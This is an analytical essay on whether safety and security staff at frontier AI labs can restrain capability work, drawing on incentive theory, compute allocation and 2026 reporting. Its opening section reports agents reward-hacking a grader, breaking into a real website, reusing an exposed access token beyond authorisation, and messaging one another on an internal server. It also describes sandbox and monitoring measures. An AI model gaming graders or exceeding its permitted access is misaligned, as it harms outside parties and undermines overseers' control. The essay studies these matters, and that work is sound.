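# Whether safety and security teams can restrain capability work inside frontier AI companies

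## What safety and security teams do in an AI company, and what gives them influence

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ researchers and engineers for capability work, which means making the models more able or more useful. They also employ safety staff, who study and reduce the harm that models could do, and security staff, who protect the company's computers and keep models under test from reaching other people's computers. These groups usually want the same things, since a company can't sell a model that deletes its customers' files. They disagree mostly about timing. One employee wants to go ahead with a test or a release, another wants to wait until someone has fixed a fault, and the company has to choose.

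### Who works there and what they gain

Capability researchers design and run the training of new models. Their successes, such as a higher test score or a task that last year's model could not do, are easy to see. They compete for research compute, the computing power that a lab keeps for research and development rather than for serving customers. Product staff turn the models into things people pay for, and they are under pressure to meet release dates and bring in revenue. That pressure was strong at OpenAI in 2026. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company was preparing to list its shares, its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

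Safety staff include alignment researchers, who try to make models act as their developers intend, and evaluators, who measure dangerous abilities. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, its name for work on catastrophic risks. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed the duties: working out how a model might cause harm, testing what it can do, setting risk thresholds, and determining when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release. Security staff guard the company's systems, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Much of this work is routine, such as patching software, sorting alerts and limiting access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) describes a newer task, in which OpenAI's models search the company's own systems for routes an attacker could take.

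Success is harder to define for these staff, because a good year in security is one without incidents. The pay is high. OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer, Agent Security* gives a range of $266,000 to $445,000 plus equity, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* gives $295,000 to $445,000 for a preparedness researcher. An engineer with equity may lower the value of her own shares by delaying a release, but a serious break-in would lower it too.

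Executives settle the disputes that staff cannot settle among themselves, and they are responsible for revenue as well as accidents. Employees told The New York Times, in a report reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security. The leads for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Staff can therefore raise a concern about a test environment through two separate reporting lines. The executives answer to a board. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees safety and security practices, but board members do not run tests and depend on others for most of what they know.

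### Why agents need both kinds of staff

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks. Labs train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But a grader can reward a result without detecting how the agent got it. OpenAI's technical report on a break-in by its own agents in July 2026 describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to where the original was stored, copied the answer exactly and earned its reward, so training reinforced this behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI also acknowledged that the values models learn in training can fail to carry over to situations unlike those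 they trained on.

Labs therefore test models before release, and they also test some that they never intend to release. They run these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. To find out the most a model can do, testers often switch off safeguards that the public version has, so the sandbox has to contain the model when it is least restrained. Engineers usually have to leave narrow openings in the sandbox because agents need software packages and sometimes web pages.

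OpenAI (2026) describes two accidents at outside testers in the summer of 2026 that had different causes. Irregular, a security company, told models that they had no internet access and had them attack a fictional target. A misconfiguration had left the internet reachable, the target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into a real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Someone checking the network could have prevented this regardless of how the model behaved. In the other case, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download tools. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol then reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed and registered accounts with outside companies, although the institute had authorised it to attack only a simulated network. The connection worked as planned,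 but the model's conduct and the instructions, which never spelled out how agents could use the internet, were at fault, and both are matters for people who study models.

Safety and security professionals interpret such events differently. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, describes safety researchers treating them largely as a crisis for alignment, while security practitioners saw companies skipping basic precautions. The essay sides mostly with the security practitioners, though it also argues that nobody has yet solved the problem of controlling more capable agents. OpenAI's technical report concludes that recognising this kind of behaviour can require alignment, safety, security and post-training staff to work together (post-training is the late stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour). That seems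 right, but a hazard that concerns four teams may end up being no single team's responsibility.

### Five sources of influence

A group has internal influence if it can change what the company does when another group would prefer otherwise. Being consulted is not enough. A team can gain this influence in at least five ways.

Stop authority is a formal right to halt a training run, test or release without first persuading the people who run it. OpenAI created a version of it after July 2026. When its monitoring system pages staff about a severe alert, they may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which matters more than the exact time limit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior safety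 staff from across the company, has a weaker power because it only makes recommendations, and the leadership decides whether to follow them.

A team that controls people and compute can fix a fault itself instead of asking others to. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, reported that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, an executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. Security work gained many engineers, but a product executive held the power to assign them.

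Status is how much weight colleagues give someone's judgement before hearing the evidence. It matters most for people without formal authority. In its advertisement for an agent-security engineer, OpenAI asks for someone comfortable with "driving consensus" and able to balance security against performance and usability. An engineer who could stop a test on their own authority would have less need to build consensus.

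All of these depend on access to information, since nobody can object to a test they have not heard about. In early July 2026, shortly before the break-in, OpenAI's incident response leaders did not know that agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server, although another team had noticed in May.

Finally, employees can threaten to resign or speak out. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, left in 2026 and criticised the company in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he considered OpenAI's thinking nearly impossible to change from inside. The threat is strongest before anyone carries it out, because a person who has left no longer sees the test plans. Making the threat is also risky. Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute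 Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The three had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, but the company denies that it fired them for speaking out.

A team can have a lot of one kind of influence and little of the others. The head of preparedness whom OpenAI sought in 2025 would have a base salary of $550,000, a senior title and a close view of what new models could do. The role offered status and information, but the company's leadership made the release decisions that its work informed. By August 2026, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team and divided its work among existing teams, which OpenAI denied. An on-call engineer, by contrast, may have the right to stop an experiment but no say over budgets, hiring or what happens once the experiment restarts.

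### An invented case: the open proxy

Suppose a lab is testing how well a new model can break into computers. Several hundred agents are running in a sandbox with their safeguards off, and the model is due for release in nine days. A security engineer finds that a proxy server meant only to fetch software packages will forward requests to any internet address. She sees no sign that an agent has exploited this. A proper repair will take two days, while a quick block would cut off the packages and spoil the run.

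She has no authority to stop the test, so she has to find people who will agree with her. Even a rule like OpenAI's might not help her, because it starts with an alert about something a model has done, and no model has done anything yet.

| Person | What the engineer needs from them | What two days' delay costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Security manager | To press the case with other departments | Goodwill, which the manager will need for the next fault |
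| Infrastructure lead | To take the sandbox down and repair it | Engineers' time, and questions about who left the route open |
| Evaluation lead | To abandon a half-finished run | Results that the safety review needs before release |
| Research lead | To rearrange the use of research compute | Idle chips and a late start for the next experiment |
| Product manager | To accept a later release | A missed date, perhaps behind a competitor |
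| Executive | To decide if any of the others refuses | Revenue, and an awkward conversation with investors |

The test can continue even if none of these people is careless, because it continues by default and a single refusal means the engineer has to go to the next level. The evaluation lead is also part of the safety staff. The run is meant to measure how dangerous the model is, and if the release date does not move, stopping now means releasing the model with less testing. The dispute is therefore not simply between safety staff and capability staff.

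Suppose the chance of an agent finding the route in those two days is one in fifty. If the lab stops the test, 49 times out of 50 the delay prevents nothing, and in the remaining case nobody will ever learn that it prevented something. Everyone will see the delay, though, and associate it with the engineer. If the lab carries on, most likely nothing happens and nobody is blamed, although the engineer may look like someone who worries too much. Economists have formal models of this asymmetry. If the agent does find the route, people will ask why the security staff failed to isolate the sandbox, and the engineer will need her emails to show that she raised the problem.

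A run of good luck also changes what people think is normal. If a company leaves a proxy open and nothing goes wrong, it will find it easier to leave the next one open. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for the way repeated departures from a safety standard come to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. The programmer Simon Willison summarises the idea by saying that organisations that get away with relaxing their standards start to make that attitude part of their culture.

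The outside testers had an easier decision because they were responding to something that had already happened, and neither had a product of its own that depended on the result. Irregular paused its evaluations after a model had broken into a real website, and the AI Security Institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, three days after the evaluation began.

### Three questions, and the evidence for each

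Only disagreements can show whether capability and product teams have more internal influence than safety and security staff. If a security engineer herself thinks a test can continue without waiting for a proxy, nobody has overruled her, so the case doesn't show which side has more influence.

If they do have more, incentives are only one possible cause. Executives may have weighed the risk honestly and thought it small, or may not have understood it. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of a security company, told The New York Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and focused more on beating competitors than on securing its infrastructure. Rapid growth is a separate explanation from the focus on competitors, because it would leave gaps even in a company where everyone wanted to close them.

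The imbalance need not leave hazards uncorrected. In a company with a good safety culture, meaning the shared norms and practices that decide how an organisation treats hazards when they conflict with output, the infrastructure lead would repair the proxy without any pressure from the engineer. A powerful safety team does not guarantee that hazards are corrected, since a central risk team can become, as TNW's article notes, a place where people file warnings and do not act on them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the labs' safety frameworks, the published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and noted that there is no consensus on an acceptable level of risk. A narrower, workable test is whether the company left a fault in place that its own staff had found and could have fixed.

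Theory mainly helps explain causes. It can show that sensible people with ordinary incentives would neglect prevention, but not that they did so at a particular lab. Figures on staff and computing power show what a company gives each kind of work, but a team of five with the authority to stop a project may have more influence than a team of fifty without it. Written rules show who has authority on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 90% for having a risk committee of managers, 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model, and 0% for naming a person responsible for each risk. These scores rate the written framework and don't show whether the committee has ever stopped anything.

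Interviews and surveys show more of daily life inside the companies. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", which is a claim about their motives. But people who resign or talk to reporters are not a random sample of employees. Case histories can follow one disagreement from the first warning to the outcome, so they bear on all three questions. But the public mostly hears of cases that ended in an accident or in a pause the company chose to announce, and does not hear about a proxy that someone quietly repaired.

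Older hazardous industries are better documented than AI companies. Official investigators of accidents in spaceflight, oil refining and aviation could often obtain internal documents and question the managers involved, and statistical studies can compare many firms or sites, including those where nothing went wrong. These investigations and studies are therefore the best evidence on whether incentives lead companies to neglect safety and whether that neglect causes harm. It is uncertain how far the findings apply to companies that train AI models, because the main hazard at these companies can change every few months, unlike at a refinery.

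## Theories of why organisations under-reward prevention

Managers can reward only what they can observe, so the engineer who found the open proxy would have had little to gain from stopping the test, even if her managers wanted a secure sandbox. Economists and organisation theorists studied this problem for decades before frontier labs existed.

### Rewards for work that managers can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In one example, tests measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity and creative thinking badly, so a bonus for test scores gives a schoolteacher a reason to spend less time on curiosity, even if the school values it more.

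In the model, the employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. The employer receives the benefits but cannot see the effort, only a performance measure that equals effort plus random error. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The employee dislikes pay that varies with luck, and the employer has to compensate for that. For a task that does not compete with any other, the best rate is

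α = B / (1 + rcσ²)

Here B is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort, r is the employee's dislike of risk, c is how steeply the burden of effort rises for the employee, and σ² is the variance of the random error. If there is no error, the employee receives the full value B. If B is 2, r and c are both 1 and the variance is 9, the rate falls to 0.2, a tenth of the value. The employer knows the task matters, but paying more for such a noisy measure would mostly reward luck.

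Measures of prevention are very noisy. Suppose a repair lowers a lab's yearly chance of a serious accident from 10% to 8%. A manager, who has only one lab, would need about 3,200 labs with the repair and 3,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The problem is worse when tasks compete for the same working hours, because the employee moves time to whichever task pays more. An employer who cannot measure one task can then protect it only by paying less for the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme case, in which the employer can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their care. If careless work makes the whole job worthless, the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor does not mind risk, because any bonus for finishing on time would draw all of the contractor's attention to the deadline.

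This result assumes that people will do some work without extra pay. In the model, the employee enjoys working up to a limit and, on a fixed wage, is willing to divide their time as the employer prefers. That seems reasonable for people who chose to study the dangers of AI. But promotion and colleagues' respect can act like a bonus if they depend on visible results, so a lab that paid everyone a flat salary could still reward capability work more strongly.

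Employers can also use rules in place of rewards. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should restrict an employee's private business at work more tightly when the main job is hard to measure, and they interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to poor measurement. The same reasoning applies to a lab, though this stretches the model a little. If nobody may start a test until someone has checked the proxy, the check no longer depends on how anyone's bonus is set.

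Another remedy is to divide the work between employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two employees should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, with stronger incentives for the second. They also find that two people should never share responsibility for the same task, which bears on hazards that concern four teams at once. Labs that employ separate safety staff roughly follow this design. It removes a safety researcher's temptation to spend the week on a benchmark score, but it turns a conflict over one person's time into a dispute between departments, and their model does not cover how such disputes end. Some tasks are also hard to divide. For example, an engineer building a training environment also decides how carefully to close it off.

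### A week of capability work or a week of safety work

The size of the problem depends on how much each kind of work is worth and how much of that value managers credit to the employee. In a hypothetical lab, a week of capability work is worth 1 unit to the firm, and managers give the employee credit for all of it. A week of safety work lowers the chance of an accident costing 100 units by 2 percentage points, so its expected value is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, twice that of capability work. But managers credit the employee with only a tenth of that, or 0.2 units. An employee who wants credit therefore chooses capability work, and the firm loses 1 unit of expected value each time.

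If managers credited a fraction k of the value of safety work, the employee would receive 2k. This matches the 1 received for capability work only when k is one half, so raising the credit from a tenth to a quarter, or even to 40%, would not change anyone's choice. The firm could instead reduce the credit for capability work to below 0.2. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage is the limiting case of this approach. A lab that reduced this credit alone might lose researchers to competitors that still rewarded capability work.

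So far we have assumed that the firm bears the whole loss. If strangers or the public bear part of it, safety work is worth less to the firm.

| Share of the loss that the firm bears | Value of a safety week to the firm | Credit needed for staff to match capability work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 63% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 0.8 | Full credit is not enough |

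A firm that bears less than half of the loss would prefer capability work, so its staff are already doing what it wants, and better bonuses for safety would not serve its interests. A firm that bears more than half wants safety work, but its own reward system prevents it. An outsider sees staff doing capability work at both firms. Better internal credit for safety work could solve the second firm's problem, but the first firm needs something that makes it bear more of the harm.

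The example also assumes that safety work is the better use of the week. If a week of safety work lowered the chance of the accident by only half a percentage point, it would be worth 0.5, and capability work would be the right choice even for a firm that bore the entire loss. A lab that spends little on prevention may be neglecting it, or may have run out of useful prevention work to do.

### How shortcuts become routine

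Holmstrom and Milgrom model a single choice by an employee. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines how such choices build up over months and years. Repenning and Sterman conducted more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, oil, semiconductors and cars, and developed simulation models alongside them.

In Repenning and Sterman's account, output depends on the hours people work and on the condition of the process, meaning the machines, methods and skills they work with. An hour spent on maintenance instead of production reduces today's output but raises the output of many later hours. When a team falls behind its target, managers press people to work harder. Once staff have given up their breaks and evenings, the only hours left to move into production are those for maintenance and training. Output rises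 at once, and because machines do not wear out in a week, breakdowns increase only later. The team then falls behind again, with even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap", where "capability" means the quality of the process, not the abilities of an AI model.

Managers in the trap get misleading feedback. Suppose each person is pressed to find six more hours a week, and finds two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping maintenance and training. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. Staff make the error worse by hiding their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hid known defects, hoping somebody else's would come out first.

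Repenning and Sterman found that firms promote people who rescue late projects. Over time, senior management fills up with people who are good in emergencies and who favour others like themselves. Current incentives therefore influence who will set future incentives, an effect missing from the multitask model, which treats the employer's preferences as fixed.

Some companies have escaped the trap of neglecting prevention. The chemical company Du Pont was spending 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. It developed a simulation game that let staff experience the trap in a few hours, then introduced planned maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. At BP's refinery in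 Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme, but the average time between pump failures later lengthened from 12 months to 58. Members of one team there had known for eight years that the refinery was wasting butane by burning it, and how to stop it. Fixing the problem took two weeks and $5,000, and saved $1.5 million a year.

That case would count as neglect under almost any definition, and it cost the company money, so harm to outsiders cannot explain the neglect. Still, Repenning and Sterman chose Du Pont and BP as examples of success, and nobody assigned plants to the programme at random. Pumps also fail often, so staff at Lima could see maintenance working as failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. A lab could count misconfigured sandboxes in the same way and reward people for reducing the number, but it can't count catastrophes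 that have never occurred.

Repenning and Sterman also point out that improvements don't last as long where products and people change quickly. That gives AI companies a legitimate reason to invest less in some kinds of prevention, since a safeguard designed for one model may be useless for its successor. An isolated network, however, would probably outlast several generations of models.

### How departments gain power

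In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), Hickson, Hinings and colleagues looked to the division of labour, rather than managers' personalities or ranks, to explain why some departments have power over others. According to Hickson's later account of the research, *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a department gains power when it can cope with uncertainty, when others cannot easily replace it, and when its work is central to theirs. The other departments then depend on something it controls. KBManage's *Strategic Contingency* gives the example of an engineering unit that quickly repairs breakdowns that interrupt everyone else's work.

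The sociologist Charles Perrow asked people at 12 manufacturing firms which department was most powerful. According to the blog post *Power within organizations* (2012), they named sales in 10 of the firms, and research and development almost always came last. Perrow attributed sales' power to its position between the firm and its customers. Researchers are therefore not automatically powerful. In a frontier lab, though, capability researchers reduce the uncertainty that worries executives most, which is whether the next model will be good enough. They are also hard to replace, and every other department needs the model. On Hickson's theory, they would be powerful even if everyone in the company valued safety highly.

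Hickson's team tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which were easy to compare because they had similar departments, and he reports clear results. Later support is more mixed. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, found partial support for a modified version among 54 administrators at five universities. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* linked executives' power to whether they dealt with their industry's main demand on the firm. The theory has held up reasonably well, but mostly in organisations that change more slowly than an AI company.

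A serious break-in should be a good test of this theory. Before the break-in, executives worry mainly about the next model. Afterwards they also worry about whether the lab can run its tests at all, and security staff are best placed to resolve that. The theory implies that security staff would gain power only if three conditions hold. Colleagues must believe that security staff can cope, and the break-in is evidence that they did not. Security staff must be hard to replace, and a lab that can hire an outside security company has less need of its own team. Other departments must also depend on security staff for their daily work, which is more likely if security staff operate the sandbox than if they write advice about it.

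Power may also shift slowly. Salancik and Pfeffer argue in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* that formal authority, central control and management information systems tend to insulate an organisation from its environment. Executives whose weekly reports consist of test scores and release dates might soon go back to focusing on those.

OpenAI's response to the July 2026 break-in partly fits the theory, since it gave on-call staff the right to end experiments and added engineers to security work. But a product executive ordered those engineers over from production, and if they can do security work, the security staff are easier to replace. Bad publicity could also have produced both changes without any lasting shift in power. A better test would be whether security staff can win a dispute a year later, without a recent incident to cite. The theory suggests that this would be difficult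 for a successful team, because preventing further break-ins removes the uncertainty that gave the team its power.

### Races between companies

Executives also have to consider competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, for enmity, is how much the team minds losing.

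Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − d, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it holds back, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It will hold back as long as s is no greater than d/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

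Adding more teams tends to shrink the gap between the best two, which leaves less room for safety. More information can also make disaster more likely. Suppose two teams draw their skill at random between 0 and 1, with an enmity of 1. If neither knows even its own skill, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both know everything, safety equals the gap between their skills, which averages one third. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that learn the race is close cut their precautions.

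The model has one winner and one decision, and each team in it is a single decision-maker with no safety department to overrule. Real companies release many models, and a two-day delay rarely decides anything. But executives who believe they are in such a race will value capability work more. If rivalry raised the value of a capability week in the invented lab from 1 to 3, the firm would prefer it to a safety week worth 2, even if safety work received full credit and the firm bore the whole loss.

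### Dividing a lab's computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a single lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan asks whether capability researchers or customers should give up compute when safety research needs more. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), applies the same division to competing labs.

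The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan assumed these shares, guided partly by figures Anthropic has published. Total compute doubles every six months. Capability research has diminishing returns, so halving its share delays the end by only 4.1 months.

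Danger increases with capability. Some of it accumulates with each month the lab spends at a dangerous level, and some comes with each increase in capability, however gradual. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning at the starting safety share would happen without any dedicated compute, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as a scenario, not an estimate.

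A regulator then chooses the division of compute that minimises the chance of catastrophe. The division may not reduce customers' service by more than a fixed amount (in the main case, 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months) or delay any level of capability by more than a year. If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers and the shares stay constant, safety receives 14.8%, capability research keeps its 50% and customers' share falls to 35.2%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers the risk further, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the later danger. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a scenario with a lower starting risk.

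Whether to take compute from capability research as well depends on what happens after the 18 months. Taking compute from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because delaying capability research gives safety research time to catch up. But the delay also postpones when customers can have the chips that capability research no longer needs. If customers could use all of those chips at once, the reduction in danger per unit of lost service would be 0.084 when customers give up the compute and 0.062 when researchers do. If customers could use none of them, the figure for researchers would rise to 0.111. The answer changes when customers' final share of compute is 63.5%.

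The advantage of slowing research also disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes. A slower lab then mostly spends longer at each dangerous level without learning enough to make up for it.

The lab in Gan's model has no interests of its own and carries out the regulator's plan, so the model can't explain why a company would neglect safety. It is more useful as a benchmark. Under its assumptions, a neutral planner would almost triple safety's share of compute and leave capability research alone, at least in the main case. Safety staff asking for more compute would then compete mainly with product staff, who can point to customers and revenue.

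### Commercial reasons to invest in safety

Product staff may not want to resist, because companies that buy agents want them to work reliably. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, distinguishes accidents that harm a product's users from accidents that harm other people. When users are harmed, market forces add to the pressure from legal liability, because customers can switch to a competitor. Trout finds that markets do too little to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, but the distinction does not depend on that proposal. If a lab's agent breaks into a stranger's website, the stranger may not be a customer of the lab and so may have no business to withdraw.

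Commercial benefits can change the firm's preference without changing what its staff do. Suppose the invented lab bears only 30% of the loss, so that a week of safety work is worth 0.6 to it, and the week also improves the product by 0.5. The total is 1.1, and the firm now prefers safety work. If managers give full credit for the visible improvement and a tenth of the credit for the rest, the employee receives 0.56 and still chooses capability work. Firms would also tend to favour safety work that customers notice over work that protects outsiders.

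Liability moves the firm up the table by making it bear more of the loss, but only up to the value of its assets. A company worth 40 that causes a loss of 100 can pay at most 40. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and in the example it would prefer capability work however strict the courts were. This would not apply to a company worth several times the loss. Executives may also discount the loss because they expect the government to rescue the company or because they are overconfident. Trout thinks such overconfidence is common among founders in a young industry.

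An incident can also damage a company's reputation, which gives executives a reason to listen to security staff. But the public may blame the whole industry for one company's accident. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. If four equally large labs shared the damage from an accident costing 100, the lab that caused it would bear 25, and a week of safety work would be worth only 0.5 to it. Each lab would want the others to be careful, so all four would have a reason to support common rules that none would adopt alone.

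Some safety research also improves products, so a company can justify it without mentioning accidents. For example, a method that gets a model to follow its developers' intentions can also make it follow a customer's instructions. However, competitors may benefit from published methods without paying for them, which Trout lists among the reasons the industry underinvests. Gan points out that legitimate safety research can also advance capability, and that outsiders have difficulty telling safety work from capability work. A company could therefore report higher spending on safety while its staff kept doing much the same work.

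## Staff, computing power and pay devoted to safety

Almost no frontier lab publishes what it spends on safety. The public has only one outsider's count of staff and one week of computing figures from Anthropic. The public knows more about pay because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus to list its shares in November 2026.

### How many people work on safety

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the labs about their safety staff. They declined to give numbers, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. According to the column, which Mint reprinted, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Anthropic employed 119 of them.

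Glass.ai interpreted safety work broadly. It looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. It also counted people who keep AI tools secure, so the total mixes safety staff with some security staff. But a search of public pages misses anyone who doesn't describe their work online, and security engineers may have good reasons to keep theirs private.

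OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive safety team. xAI did not reply.

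Anthropic's objection is partly fair. An engineer on a capability team who closes off a training environment is doing safety work, and a search of job titles would miss her. But the objection can't be checked without a count of such staff. For safety staff to make up a tenth of the workforce, Glass.ai would have had to miss about 730 people, or nearly two for each one it found. That is possible if the labs define safety work loosely enough. The 11,000 also include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who work on safety is probably higher than 3.4%.

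The count also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so 119 people would be 13% of the earlier workforce and 2% of the later one. If a safety team had doubled over those 21 months, its share of the workforce would still have fallen by almost two thirds.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies for the name and mission of each technical safety team and its approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers, counting each person once. Five companies returned the survey.

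| Company | Safety teams it named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight sub-teams and projects | No number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
| Google DeepMind | No published answer to this question | No number |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | No number |
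| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |

The only number came from Z.ai, a Chinese company. Anthropic had given the same list of teams, again without numbers, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). xAI did not return the 2026 survey, and the index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Even a list of teams can be misleading, since the first sub-team on OpenAI's list, Preparedness, has reportedly been broken up, though the company denies this.

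Even less information is public about security staff. No frontier lab appears to publish how many people protect its systems or what it pays for that work, and the institute's question covers research on models, not security staff. When OpenAI moved production engineers to security work in August 2026, outsiders learned what fraction had moved but not how many.

### One week of computing power at Anthropic

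Safety researchers also need research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without it cannot find out which of their ideas work. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If safety research followed the same equation, doubling only the staff would raise its output by 46%, and doubling only the compute would raise it by 37%. Doubling both would double the output. But the equation describes progress in making AI more capable, and much safety research probably depends more on people.

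On 17 September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety had received about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July. The share was about 12% for research led by AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic defined safety work as alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

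Some projects advance both safety and capability. A tool for looking inside a model might reveal deception and also show why a training run is going badly. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced both equally, and therefore called its figures conservative. If such projects took 10% of research compute, for example, dividing that compute evenly between the two categories would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%.

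A good reason to classify such work strictly is that companies would want to relabel their projects if the compute they could use for capability were limited. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider how a law or a voluntary agreement could set such a limit. For that reason, they would rather count some harmless work as capability than let real capability work escape. They also think the boundary is too blurred for an exact definition. Anthropic's rule settles only cases that fall evenly between safety and capability. Evaluations, for example, count as safety work, but capability researchers can also use a test of what a model can do to learn whether their training worked.

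A single week may not be typical either. If Anthropic had started a large training run the following week and doubled its capability compute, safety's share would have fallen to about 3% without any cut to safety compute. Anthropic says it will publish its measurements regularly, and a series of them would be much more informative than one.

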